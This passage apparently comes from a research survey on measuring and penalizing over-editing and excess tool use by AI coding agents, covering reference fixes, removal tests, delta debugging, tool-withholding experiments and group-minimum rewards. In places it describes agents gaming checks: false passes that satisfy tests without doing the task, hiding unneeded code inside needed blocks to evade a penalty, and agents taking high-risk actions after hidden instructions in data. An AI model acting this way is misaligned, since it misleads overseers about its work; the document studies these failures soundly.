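Some of the excess was waste. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, an agent called GTA1 used all 100 of its steps and failed. It spent 72 of them in loops, mostly because the component that chooses where to click kept returning the wrong coordinates. Across GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps, such loops took up 66% of the steps.

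All these agents date from 2025 or earlier. Several developers have since reported above-human success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), but success rates don't measure how many steps the agents take. The efficient runs of 2026 models in *DetourBench* suggest that the gap may have narrowed, though its tasks are much more restricted.

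### Distance from a minimal fix

A recorded patch may be larger than the task requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) reduced this problem by creating the bugs themselves. They broke each of 400 short, working Python functions with one or two small changes, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and used the reversal of those changes as the reference fix. Half of these fixes change a single token (here a keyword, name or symbol), and none changes more than two lines.

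Their measure of excess is d(M,C) − d(G,C), the size comparison described above. d is the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tokens into another) divided by the length of the longer sequence. For one bug with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines that checked inputs, converted data types and resampled curves, none of which the tests required. When three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, the measure agreed with the majority about which was easier to review in 94.8% of the cases where they reached a verdict.

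Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and slightly more repairs passed. To get a larger and more lasting reduction, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 4,141 damaged programs. The model produced 16 repairs for each program, and a method similar to GRPO compared them using this reward:

- 0.1 minus the excess, for a repair that passes the tests
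- −0.2, for a repair that fails

The reference fixes were more useful for measuring size than as examples to copy. A copy of the model trained to reproduce them directly did better on the kinds of damage it had trained on, repairing 93.2% of programs, compared with 80.2% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. But on unfamiliar kinds of damage, it repaired only 45.8%, compared with 78.2%. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%, while the other model's rose slightly to 33.2%.

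Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, leave the reference out of the reward entirely. They measure the edit cost of a repair as the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program. A failed repair gets 0, and a correct one gets

1 − β · σ((cost − average cost)/standard deviation),

where the average and standard deviation cover the correct repairs in the same group. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In their main setting β is 0.05, and the penalty applies only when at least 80% of the group's repairs are correct. The reference appears only in the evaluation, which counts the repairs that are correct and no larger than the reference fix.

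The same study found that rewarding a model only for passing made over-editing worse. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this training raised the share of Python repairs that were correct from 86.3% to 89.8%, but lowered the share that were both correct and no larger than the reference from 60.7% to 47.4%. In Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the share meeting both conditions fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

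*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary training on examples instead of a reward. The examples are 1,535 pairs of buggy and fixed programs. A program aligns each pair and marks the tokens in the fix that could have been copied from the buggy version. Errors on those tokens count twice as much in training, so the model learns to copy by default and is more likely to preserve what the reference preserved. The method does not set an allowance or penalize excess.

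Here is how each method changed correctness and edit size:

| Method and test | Compared with | Repairs that pass | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, unfamiliar damage | Reward for passing only | 73.5% → 78.2% | Excess 0.189 → 0.050 |
| Zhu and colleagues, real Java bugs | Untrained model | 7.4% → 7.0% | Excess 0.114 → 0.060 |
| Ke and colleagues, Python | Reward for passing only | 89.8% → 91.2% | Correct and no larger than reference: 47.4% → 81.6% |
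| Ke and colleagues, Verilog | Reward for passing only | 68.4% → 68.7% | Correct and no larger than reference: 8.5% → 68.1% |
| *PAFT*, real Java bugs | Same training, equal weights | 8.3% → 10.1% | Characters edited: 111.2 → 80.7 |

Edits shrank in every row, and correctness rose or barely moved. But stronger pressure can make results worse. When Ke and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.25, correct Python repairs fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. In *PAFT*, when copied tokens counted four times instead of twice, the pass rate dropped back to 8.2% and the average edit grew to 106.9 characters. All of these tests use single functions or files with fairly local bugs, where preserving most of the code is nearly always right. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude refactoring and new features from their study.

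Repairs that span a whole repository are harder to judge by size. *RECAP* (Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that successful agent patches contain about twice as many changes as developers' patches, and that prompts asking for minimal changes barely help. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports this result and finds a similar ratio of 2.33 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. Outside test files, though, agents changed 1.09 times as many lines as developers. An allowance equal to the total number of lines the developer changed would therefore penalize mostly tests, which a reviewer may want. Counting tests separately from other code avoids this, but developers' patches also contain code that the task does not need.

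### When the right patch is empty

Sometimes a reported bug has already been fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built a benchmark for this case, FixedBench, from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They applied the developer's fix to the code, then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response is to leave the code alone, though the agent may add tests or documentation. Five recent models, each running in a coding agent product, changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases.

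The allowance for code changes here is zero, which leaves the relative penalty undefined. Slack does not help when it is a percentage, because 50% of zero is still zero. The methods above handle the problem in different ways:

- Abdelaziz and colleagues use a separate reward for tasks whose reference contains no calls, giving 1 if the agent makes none and 0 otherwise.
- Paprunia and colleagues replace an expected count of zero with one, which avoids dividing by zero but treats a single needless call as no excess.
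- The distance used by Zhu and colleagues still works because they divide by the length of the program, not by the size of the fix. But a needless line in a very long program then costs almost nothing.

The separate reward is clear but crude, because changing one line scores the same as rewriting the module. If every attempt in a GRPO group makes some needless change, they all score 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group. An absolute penalty that deducts a fixed amount per changed line would still favor the attempt that changed least.

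Rewarding inaction can also lead an agent to do nothing when the code needs work. Gloaguen and colleagues show a similar effect with prompts. When given only the bug report for code that needed no fix, Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 65.0% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug first and to abstain if there was nothing to fix raised this to 80.5%, and raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 60.5% to 88.5%. Telling the models to reproduce the bug without mentioning abstention did not help. The researchers then tried 150 tasks in which a weaker agent's incorrect fix was already in place, so the code still needed work. On these tasks, the prompt that allowed abstention increased how often Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone from 70.7% to 81.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 77.3% to 93.6%. A training set that contains tasks with an empty reference probably needs half-fixed tasks as well, so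 that the agent has to check the code instead of learning to do nothing.

### When a valid solution differs from the reference

The main objection to reference-based allowances is that the reference records only one of a task's good solutions. In the earlier date-format example, if the reference installs the package, an allowance based on lines counts 24 of the shared parser's 30 lines as excess, even though the parser saves the user from adding a dependency. Allowances based on sets have the same weakness. An agent that reformats a spreadsheet with one short script may take fewer steps than the human reference in *OSWorld-Human*, but the scripting tool would fall outside a set drawn from that reference.

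Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence of how often this happens. A reviewer examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged 79 to contain unnecessary edits, 17 to be valid alternative fixes and 4 to be unclear. So the measure was wrong for about one in six of these repairs, which were to short functions with a deliberately small fix. It is likely to be wrong more often on larger tasks, which leave more room for different designs.

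During training, the harm depends on the other attempts in the GRPO group. If every attempt writes the parser in the same way, the shared excess cancels out. If some attempts install the package instead, the update favors them, and the agent learns the reference author's preferences as well as economy.

One reply is to accept several routes. The coverage term in *Synthesize and Reward* already does this for the order of calls. In the meeting task, the agent may list the attendees before or after changing the time, because neither step depends on the other. For solutions that differ in kind, researchers can collect several references and measure the agent's distance only from the nearest one, as with the alternative permission sets discussed earlier. This takes more labor, because someone has to find and check each additional solution. In *PAFT*, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their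 single reference patch per bug does not represent all acceptable fixes.

Slack takes less work, but it helps only with small differences. A slack of 50% raises the allowance for the date task from 6 lines to 9, far short of the parser's 30. It also allows a wasteful attempt as many extra lines as an unusual but sensible one.

A one-sided penalty does not penalize solutions for being smaller than the reference. Such solutions exist even when researchers create the bug themselves. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, 8.5% of correct repairs to unfamiliar damage changed fewer tokens than the reference fix. Their own reward can rise above 0.1 when the excess falls below zero, so it is not one-sided. This is reasonable when the tests are thorough. When they are not, it rewards the agent for leaving out necessary code that no test checks, whereas a one-sided penalty stops rewarding reductions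 once the agent reaches the allowance.

The total penalty needs a cap, like the one in *RoboHarness-RL*, so that a valid solution larger than the reference doesn't score below a failed one. The reward used by Zhu and colleagues gives −0.25 to a good alternative fix with an excess of 0.35, which is lower than the −0.2 it gives to a failed repair. In the main setting used by Ke and colleagues, an unusually large correct repair loses at most 0.05 and always scores above a failed one.

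## How much of a successful solution was actually needed?

A developer's patch shows that its changes are enough to complete the task, but some may be unnecessary. A removal test looks for unnecessary changes by undoing one part of a successful solution and rerunning the success check. If the check fails, the solution needed that part. If it still passes, either the part was unnecessary or the check does not cover what the part does. Researchers can run the test on a reference solution to tighten an allowance before training, or on an agent's own attempt to measure its excess without a reference.

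### Delta debugging

The idea comes from debugging. When a long input crashes a program, engineers want the shortest version that still crashes it. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this search with a method called delta debugging. In one case, the Mozilla browser crashed when printing a web page, and the algorithm took 57 tests to cut the page from 896 lines to a single line that still caused the crash.

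For a patch, the condition to preserve is that the tests still pass. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Split the changes into two groups and test each group on its own. If one passes, discard the other and start again with the group that passed.
2. If neither passes, split the changes into more and smaller groups. Test each group alone, then test everything except that group, and keep any smaller set that passes.
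3. Stop when every group is a single change and leaving out any one of them makes the tests fail.

The result is irreducible in the sense used earlier, which Zeller and Hildebrandt call "1-minimal", but it may not be the smallest possible set. Finding the smallest set could require testing every combination of changes, and 20 changes have more than a million combinations. Delta debugging needs at most n² + 3n tests for n changes, or 460 for 20, and usually far fewer.

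Its guarantee covers only the removal of single changes, which matters when parts of a patch depend on each other. Suppose a program crashes when it imports a record with an empty date. The test requires the import to succeed and the record's page to show "no date". An agent submits a patch with four parts:

| Part | Result of undoing only this part |
|---|---|
| A. The date parser returns "missing" for empty text | Passes, because B keeps empty text away from the parser |
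| B. The importer marks empty dates as missing without calling the parser | Passes, because A handles empty text |
| C. The record's page shows "no date" for a missing date | Fails |
| D. A local variable gets a clearer name | Passes |

Undoing the patch's four parts one at a time makes A, B and D each look unneeded. But undoing all three together brings back the crash because the patch needs either A or B, so only D and one of those two are unneeded. Delta debugging avoids this error because it tests sets of changes together, so it never discards both A and B. Which of the two it keeps depends on the order of the tests.

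Undoing edits one at a time can also make unnecessary edits look necessary. For example, if a patch renames a function in its definition and in the calls to it, undoing either edit alone breaks the program, although undoing both would do no harm.

### Grading agents' patches part by part

Goel and colleagues ran removal tests on thousands of agent patches with a method they call Delta Residue Attribution. It has four steps:

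1. **Replay.** A program repeats the agent's recorded file edits on the original code and notes which step last wrote each line. The researchers drop the attempt if the result differs from the patch the agent submitted.
2. **Divide.** The program splits the patch into units. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines in one file, and a new or deleted file is one unit. Each unit counts as code, test, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.
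3. **Trace.** Fixed rules and a language model label the step that wrote each unit, for example as debugging or as part of the fix.
4. **Revert.** The program undoes each unit by itself and reruns the task's tests. The unit is needed if they fail.

The score of a patch is its *necessity precision*:

NP = (units whose removal makes the tests fail) / (all units).

The four-part patch above has an NP of 1/4. The main results count only code units. The SWE-bench Verified grader resets test files before it runs, so undoing an agent's test edits cannot change the outcome.

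The study covers 7,660 successful attempts by 18 models, all working in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 are on SWE-bench Verified and 932 are on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers graded the developers' patches in the same way. These are the average shares of code units that the tests needed:

| Benchmark | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.887 | 0.864 |
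| DeepSWE | 0.797 | 0.785 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but a slightly larger share of the agents' code was needed. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, while three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, two models left significantly more unneeded code than developers, and none left significantly less.

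Small patches raise these averages. A patch with a single code unit automatically scores 1, because undoing that unit restores the original bug. Half of the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified have only one unit. Among patches with at least two, the developers' patches averaged 0.729 and the agents' averaged about 0.75.

Goel and colleagues also sorted the "extra edits", meaning unneeded units plus all test edits, by type. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where most tasks ask for new features, 58% were code and 26% were tests.

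Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code units on SWE-bench Verified as part of the fix itself, and only 154 came from debugging steps. Cutting attempts off when the agent's own tests first passed raised NP on those patches only from 0.700 to 0.710.

Models with similar success rates could leave different amounts of unneeded code. Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified and left an average of 0.34 unneeded code units per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. Across all the models, success rate and NP were unrelated on that benchmark. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59).

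The product mattered much less. When three of the models worked on the same tasks in Claude Code, their scores changed by at most 0.016. By contrast, the product strongly affected how often a model took forbidden actions in the benchmark by Qu and colleagues. Over-editing may therefore depend more on the model's training and less on the software around it.

### What the tests do not check

Developers' own solutions contained 1,317 code units, of which 434 (33%) were not needed to pass the task tests. Some of these units probably still had a purpose. Benchmark tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, so code that handles the others looks unneeded.

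To separate untested code from useless code, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write "probes", small scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each probe on three versions of the program: with the full patch, with the patch minus one unit, and with the developer's patch. Their stronger check counts a unit as needed if the tests fail without it, or if it makes the same change in behavior as the developer's patch. They probed 3,559 agent units that had failed to matter to the tests:

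| Effect of removing the unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Behavior changes, and the developer's version matches the full patch | 35.5% |
| Behavior changes, and the developer's version matches the patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| Behavior changes, with a mixed match or none | 8.5% |
| No change that the probes could detect | 11.5% |

The units in the first row do something the developer also wanted but no test covers. Those in the second row change behavior that the developer left alone, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. They make up about a tenth of the code units in the agents' patches.

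The same procedure reclassified 363 of the developers' 434 apparently unneeded units as needed. The paper reports that an average of 3% of each patch remained unneeded. Pooling all units, as the 33% figure does, gives about 5%. By either measure, most of the developers' apparent excess came from gaps in the tests.

The comparison between agents and developers also depends on the check:

| What makes a code unit needed | Agents' NP | Developers' NP |
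|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail without it, or it matches the developer's behavior | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes any behavior | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Under the second check, agents fall 4.5 percentage points behind developers, and no model is significantly ahead of them. But this check uses the developer's patch as its standard. A developer's unit counts as needed if removing it changes any behavior the probes can detect, while an agent's unit must also agree with what the developer did. The third check applies the same rule to both and puts agents slightly ahead, but it counts every unrequested change in behavior as necessary. The study therefore does not settle whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

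Zeller and Hildebrandt had already found that a stricter check leaves a larger "minimal" result. They reduced a 1,000-character input that crashed NROFF, a text-formatting program, to two characters when any crash counted and to 60 when the crash had to happen at the same place in the program. They noted that if a check compared the program's entire behavior, nearly all of the original input would become significant.

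In training, a check that is too loose can reward bad habits. Suppose researchers trim a developer's patch to the parts needed to pass its tests and use the trimmed size as the allowance. An agent that handles an untested input as the developer did will then exceed the allowance, while an agent that writes only what the tests cover will not. The problem is worse on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger patches, where only about half of the developers' code was needed to pass the tests (an NP of 0.48 to 0.50).

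### Are the added tests excess?

To find out whether the tests that agents add are useful, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in patched code from 271 tasks and ran several sets of tests against them:

| Tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own task tests | 77.1% |

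The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the task tests missed, or 5.2% of the total. This supports counting tests separately from other code, or leaving them out of the penalty.

Not every added test is valuable, though. In patches that edited tests and contained unneeded code, 37.8% of the test units referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. Without that code, those tests would have had nothing to check. Only 8.7% of the patches with test edits came from attempts in which the agent saw a test fail before its fix and pass afterward, the usual evidence that a test detects the bug.

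### Unrelated changes in human patches

Some of what developers commit is unrelated to the task. Software researchers call a commit "tangled" when it combines several purposes, such as a bug fix and a cleanup. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) examined more than 7,000 sets of changes from five Java projects and found that between 7% and 20% of bug fixes were tangled, depending on the project. These are minimum figures, because the researchers were unsure about most of the changes and left them unclassified.

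They also cite an early removal test on human patches, in which Valentin Dallmeier reduced bug fixes from two open-source projects to the changes that made the tests pass. On average, only 50% of the changed statements were responsible for the fix. Part of the other half was probably useful code that no test covered, given how much code the probes saved from removal in the newer study.

The stronger check has the opposite weakness, because it can count unrequested changes as needed. If a developer fixes a second bug in the same commit, the check counts that fix as needed because it changes the program's behavior, even though the task did not ask for it. A model that makes only the requested fix would then have a smaller footprint than the allowance, and a model that also makes other unrequested changes of the same size as the second fix would not be penalized.

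Deciding what belongs to a task sometimes takes human judgment. Herzig and Zeller argue that if a misleading function name caused a bug, renaming the function is part of the fix. But the tests would usually still pass without the rename. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) therefore had people label bug-fixing commits line by line to record which changes contributed to the fix. These labels can separate a second bug fix from the first, but someone has to produce them for every task.

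Goel and colleagues have not yet collected human labels for their units, so they checked where the units were instead. Of the agents' code units that the tests did not need, 43% were outside every function the developer had changed, compared with 18% of all the agents' code units. The removal test picks out code that a developer would probably not have written, but more than half of the units it flags are in functions the developer also changed.

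A patch can also pass its tests and still be incomplete or defective. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to solve the reported problem. The same reviewers approved only 68% of the human patches they were shown, all of which the projects had accepted.

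The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their patches in response to comments, so the rate may be lower for current agents in normal use. But no removal test would have found the patches that failed to solve the problem, because undoing parts of a patch can identify surplus code but not missing code. An allowance based on an incomplete patch may be too low for an agent that does the whole job.

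### Cleaning up without the task tests

Outside a benchmark, an agent has no hidden task tests it can use to decide which parts of a patch to remove. Goel and colleagues tried two substitutes on SWE-bench Verified. In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a closely related model, had to justify each part and drop the rest. In pruning, a program undid one code unit at a time and kept the removal if the available tests still passed. It never removed the last code unit.

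In the table below, precision is the share of removed units that were unneeded under the stronger check, and recall is the share of unneeded units that the method removed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 1.8% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 13.4% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 10.9% |
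| Removing only what that pruning and the self-audit both reject | 67.7% | 27.1% | 1.7% |

Pruning found about twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behavior that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests covered.

The 10.9% breakage rate also understates the risk. Pruning was possible on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, because the rest had no usable test command or failed a preliminary check. Pruning left 1,468 of those 2,495 unchanged because each had only one code unit. All the broken patches must be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could shorten. At that rate, pruning is better suited to suggesting removals for someone to review than to making them automatically.

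### Withholding a tool instead of undoing an edit

Removal tests also work for access. Shi and colleagues used one in *Aletheia* when they withheld requested permissions one at a time. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, extend the approach to whole sets of tools and measure necessity as a probability. For a tool t, a task, and a set S of other available tools,

necessity = P(success with S and t) − P(success with S but without t).

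A tool that raises the success rate from 5% to 93% has a necessity of 0.88, and one that makes no difference has a necessity of 0. The set S matters because if two tools can each do a job, neither seems necessary while the other is available, as with parts A and B of the four-part patch.

With M tools there are 2^M possible sets, far too many to try. PRISM runs the agent 512 times on each benchmark in a resettable sandbox, each time with some tools withheld. A small model learns from these runs to predict success from the task description and the list of available tools. PRISM chooses each new run where the prediction is most uncertain, favoring small sets and sets that contain high-risk tools. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a limited set of tools.

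In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It succeeded 93% of the time with all the tools, 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and 8% without the tool for creating a report. Withholding the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it to search the logs in 31% of its runs. Without the command line, the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. A method that selected tools by how often the agent used them would have kept the command line, one of the riskiest tools to grant.

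Luo and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether a task would still succeed with tools withheld:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy, one or two tools withheld | Accuracy, 60–80% of tools withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent uses each tool | 66.8% | 55.4% |
| The language model's own opinion | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| Which tools' outputs can serve as other tools' inputs | 76.4% | 66.2% |
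| PRISM's experiments | 88.7% | 81.4% |

The second column of results matters more for setting an allowance because the final sets are small. Across 325 tasks from three benchmarks, PRISM cut the average number of available tools from 45.7 to 9.9. Success fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers used usage counts instead of the experiments, success fell to 69.5%.

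The smaller sets also limited the damage from attacks. In 486 cases where an attacker had hidden instructions in data the agent read, the agent took at least one high-risk action 6.1% of the time, down from 58.2%.

All the benchmarks were simulations, and the agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues warn that real tools return more varied results, so a set of tools that is enough in simulation may not be enough in practice. A stronger model might also need fewer tools, or find uses for tools that the older models ignored.

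PRISM's experiments withhold a tool from an agent before it starts a task. The agent can then look for another way to do the task, as the assistant did with the logs, so the experiments test whether it needs the tool. Removal tests on patches instead undo part of a finished patch and leave the rest as it was, so they test only whether that particular solution needs the edit.

### From a removal test to an allowance

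If removing a part from a solution makes reliable tests fail, that solution needs the part in order to pass. But if the tests still pass, that doesn't prove the part is unnecessary, because it may do something else the user wants.

If a trimmed solution passes the check, the smallest footprint that can pass is no larger than that solution's. It may be much smaller, because trimming never replaces one design with another. In the earlier example, trimming would not turn the three separate date parsers into one shared parser.

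The evidence favors trimming reference patches cautiously. Removing everything the tests do not need would mostly remove code the developer had reason to write. It is safer to remove only units whose removal changes neither the test results nor the probe results, along with work that a person has identified as unrelated. On SWE-bench Verified, this would barely lower most allowances, because the probes left only about 3% of a typical developer patch unexplained.

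Researchers could also run removal tests on each attempt during training and penalize the unneeded units directly. This would answer the main objection to reference solutions, because a valid design that differs from the developer's would not be penalized as long as all of its parts were needed to pass the tests. However, it would take a lot of compute. The agents' patches averaged 4.5 units on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE, so a GRPO group of 16 successful attempts at a DeepSWE task would require about 450 extra test runs.

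An agent could also easily evade such a penalty. A unit is a block of neighboring lines, so the agent could hide unneeded code by writing it next to needed code, and a patch consisting of one large block would always score 1. Smaller units, such as single statements, would make this harder but require even more test runs.

Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded units from recorded solutions before a model trains on them, in line with the edit-aware training described earlier, but they have not yet tested this. It would take less computation, because each solution needs trimming only once, and the agent could not adapt its patches to the test. But if needed code were removed by mistake, the model would learn to leave it out.

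## What does the smallest of several successful attempts reveal?

Running removal tests on every attempt takes a lot of compute, but GRPO already makes several attempts at each task. If one attempt succeeds with two tool calls and another with eight, two calls were enough at least once. The smallest successful attempt can therefore set the allowance without a reference solution or extra test runs. However, the estimate then rests on a single attempt, often an unusual one.

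### The fewest calls in a correct attempt

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTC-PO, the best-known method of this kind. The method assumes that each combination of question and model has a minimal number of tool calls. This number isn't known in advance, so OTC-PO estimates it from the model's own attempts.

Let m be the number of calls in an attempt, and n the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. If a later round of training produces a correct attempt with fewer calls, n drops to that number, and it never rises again. The reward is the attempt's correctness (1 or 0) multiplied by an efficiency factor:

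- if n is above zero, sin(π · m/(m + n))
- if n is zero, cos(π · m/(2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls allowed

With n = 2, correct attempts with 2, 4 and 8 calls get factors of 1, 0.87 and 0.59. When n is above zero, the factor depends only on the ratio of m to n, so making twice the minimum number of calls lowers it by 0.13 whether the minimum is 2 or 20. The case n = 0 needs its own formula because the sine would give zero reward to every attempt that used a tool. With c = 4, correct attempts with 0, 1, 2 and 4 calls then get factors of 1, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50.

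The sine also falls when m is below n, but this has no effect once n is up to date, because a correct attempt with fewer calls becomes the new minimum.

Multiplying the reward for making fewer calls by correctness gives every wrong answer a reward of zero. When Wang and colleagues added the two instead, the model earned more reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

They trained 2024 models from the Qwen2.5 family to use web search on factual questions and to run code on mathematics problems. This table compares OTC-PO with the same GRPO training without the efficiency factor:

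| Test | Model size | Correct answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 3B | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 |
| Natural Questions (search) | 7B | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 3B | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 7B | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 1.5B | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.2 → 1.1 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 7B | 36.7% → 36.7% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
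| AIME 2025 (code) | 1.5B | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.3 → 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 7B | 26.7% → 23.3% | 2.1 → 0.8 |

Accuracy rose on both search tests and fell on three of the four mathematics tests. Each AIME contest year has only 30 problems, so each of those falls is a difference of one problem. On another search test, 2Wiki, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1% while its calls dropped from 2.5 to 0.9. The gains on the search tests may be partly due to steadier training, because Wang and colleagues found that GRPO training tended to collapse early and that the efficiency factor delayed the collapse.

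The paper's largest reduction, 68.3% fewer calls, comes from a version for PPO, an older training algorithm that makes only one attempt per question at each step. This version has no group of attempts from which to take a minimum, so it uses the formula for n = 0 on every question. On Natural Questions, the 7B model's accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%), but the 3B model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%.

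Other researchers have since used the same estimate. For example, *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against figures, takes the fewest calls among the group's correct attempts as its estimate and applies no penalty if no attempt is correct.

### The shortest correct answer

A parallel method limits how long a model reasons before it answers. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, sample eight answers to a problem and use the length of the shortest correct one as the target. If no answer is correct, the target is the average length. The reward is

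α · correctness − β · |length − target|,

with lengths counted in tokens. In their main results, α is 2 and β is 0.001.

On mathematics, the 7B model's answers became 62.1% shorter and its accuracy rose by 7.1%. On other subjects, its answers became 62.3% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.48%, though accuracy on one set of reasoning puzzles dropped from 68.3% to 63.1%. Part of the reduction in length came from less checking, as the share of its reasoning that the model spent verifying and correcting itself fell by 14.1 percentage points.

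Unlike OTC-PO's reward, this one can rank a correct answer below a wrong one. A correct answer 2,000 tokens longer than the target gets 0, the same as a wrong answer of exactly the target length, and an even longer correct answer gets less than 0.

### What the minimum does within a group

In the earlier group of four attempts at the forty-file rename, the smallest successful one changes only the 40 files that the task requires. Using this sampled minimum therefore gives the same rewards as using a correct allowance, and nobody has to supply a reference patch.

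But no successful attempt can be below the minimum, so among successes a penalty proportional to the excess has the same effect as a flat penalty, as explained earlier. The minimum matters only when comparing successes with failures, because it ensures that the smallest success keeps its full reward.

Using the smallest sampled success as the baseline penalizes every success that uses more, so the pressure to use less continues until all successes use the same amount.

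The minimum can also be too high, since it includes any waste that all the successful attempts share. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found that very few attempts in ordinary training avoid tools, so it is rarely clear from a group of attempts whether the model could have succeeded without them. Their method, EAPO, prevents tool use in at least two of every 16 attempts by forbidding tools in the prompt and refusing to run them.

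Compared with GRPO, EAPO reduced a 7B model's calls on knowledge questions from 2.87 to 2.08 and raised its average score from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, the score rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but calls barely changed. The model still made about one call per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, although the untrained model solved 90.2% of them without tools. Including tool-free attempts in training was evidently not enough to stop the model from making calls it didn't need. EAPO also changes how much individual tokens count in training, so some of the accuracy gains may come from that change rather than from the tool-free attempts.

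### More attempts, lower allowance

Suppose that a share p of an agent's successful attempts takes a lean route. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k successes include at least one lean attempt is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The same formula gives the chance of including a false pass, meaning an attempt that passes the success check without doing the task:

| Successful attempts | At least one lean attempt, if 10% are lean | At least one false pass, if 2% are false |
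|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% |
| 8 | 57% | 15% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% |
| 32 | 97% | 48% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The same agent on the same task will therefore tend to get a lower allowance from 32 successes than from 8. An average does not have this problem, since more attempts make it more precise without tending to raise or lower it.

Keeping n across rounds of training, as OTC-PO does, has the same effect as taking a larger sample. Ten rounds with eight successes each give 80 successes, if we ignore changes in the agent during training. Wang and colleagues found that this version trained better and more steadily, which makes sense if the extra attempts mostly find real savings.

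The number of successes also varies between tasks. An agent that solves a task a quarter of the time has only four successes in a group of 16, and the chance that at least one of them takes the lean route is one in three. If the agent always succeeds, the chance is 81%. Harder tasks therefore tend to get looser allowances for a reason unrelated to what they need. This may help, because an agent that seldom succeeds has more to gain from exploring.

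### How the minimum selects false passes

False passes tend to have small footprints because they skip work. On the rename, an agent might keep the old function name as an alias for the new one and edit only two files. The tests would pass, although the user wanted every file to use the new name. The allowance would then be two files, and a complete rename of forty files would get a reward of −0.14 with the linear penalty, or 0.15 with the formula from OTC-PO. If one pass in fifty were of this kind, the average footprint would hardly change, but the false pass would set the minimum in any group that contained one, which is why the last column of the table matters.

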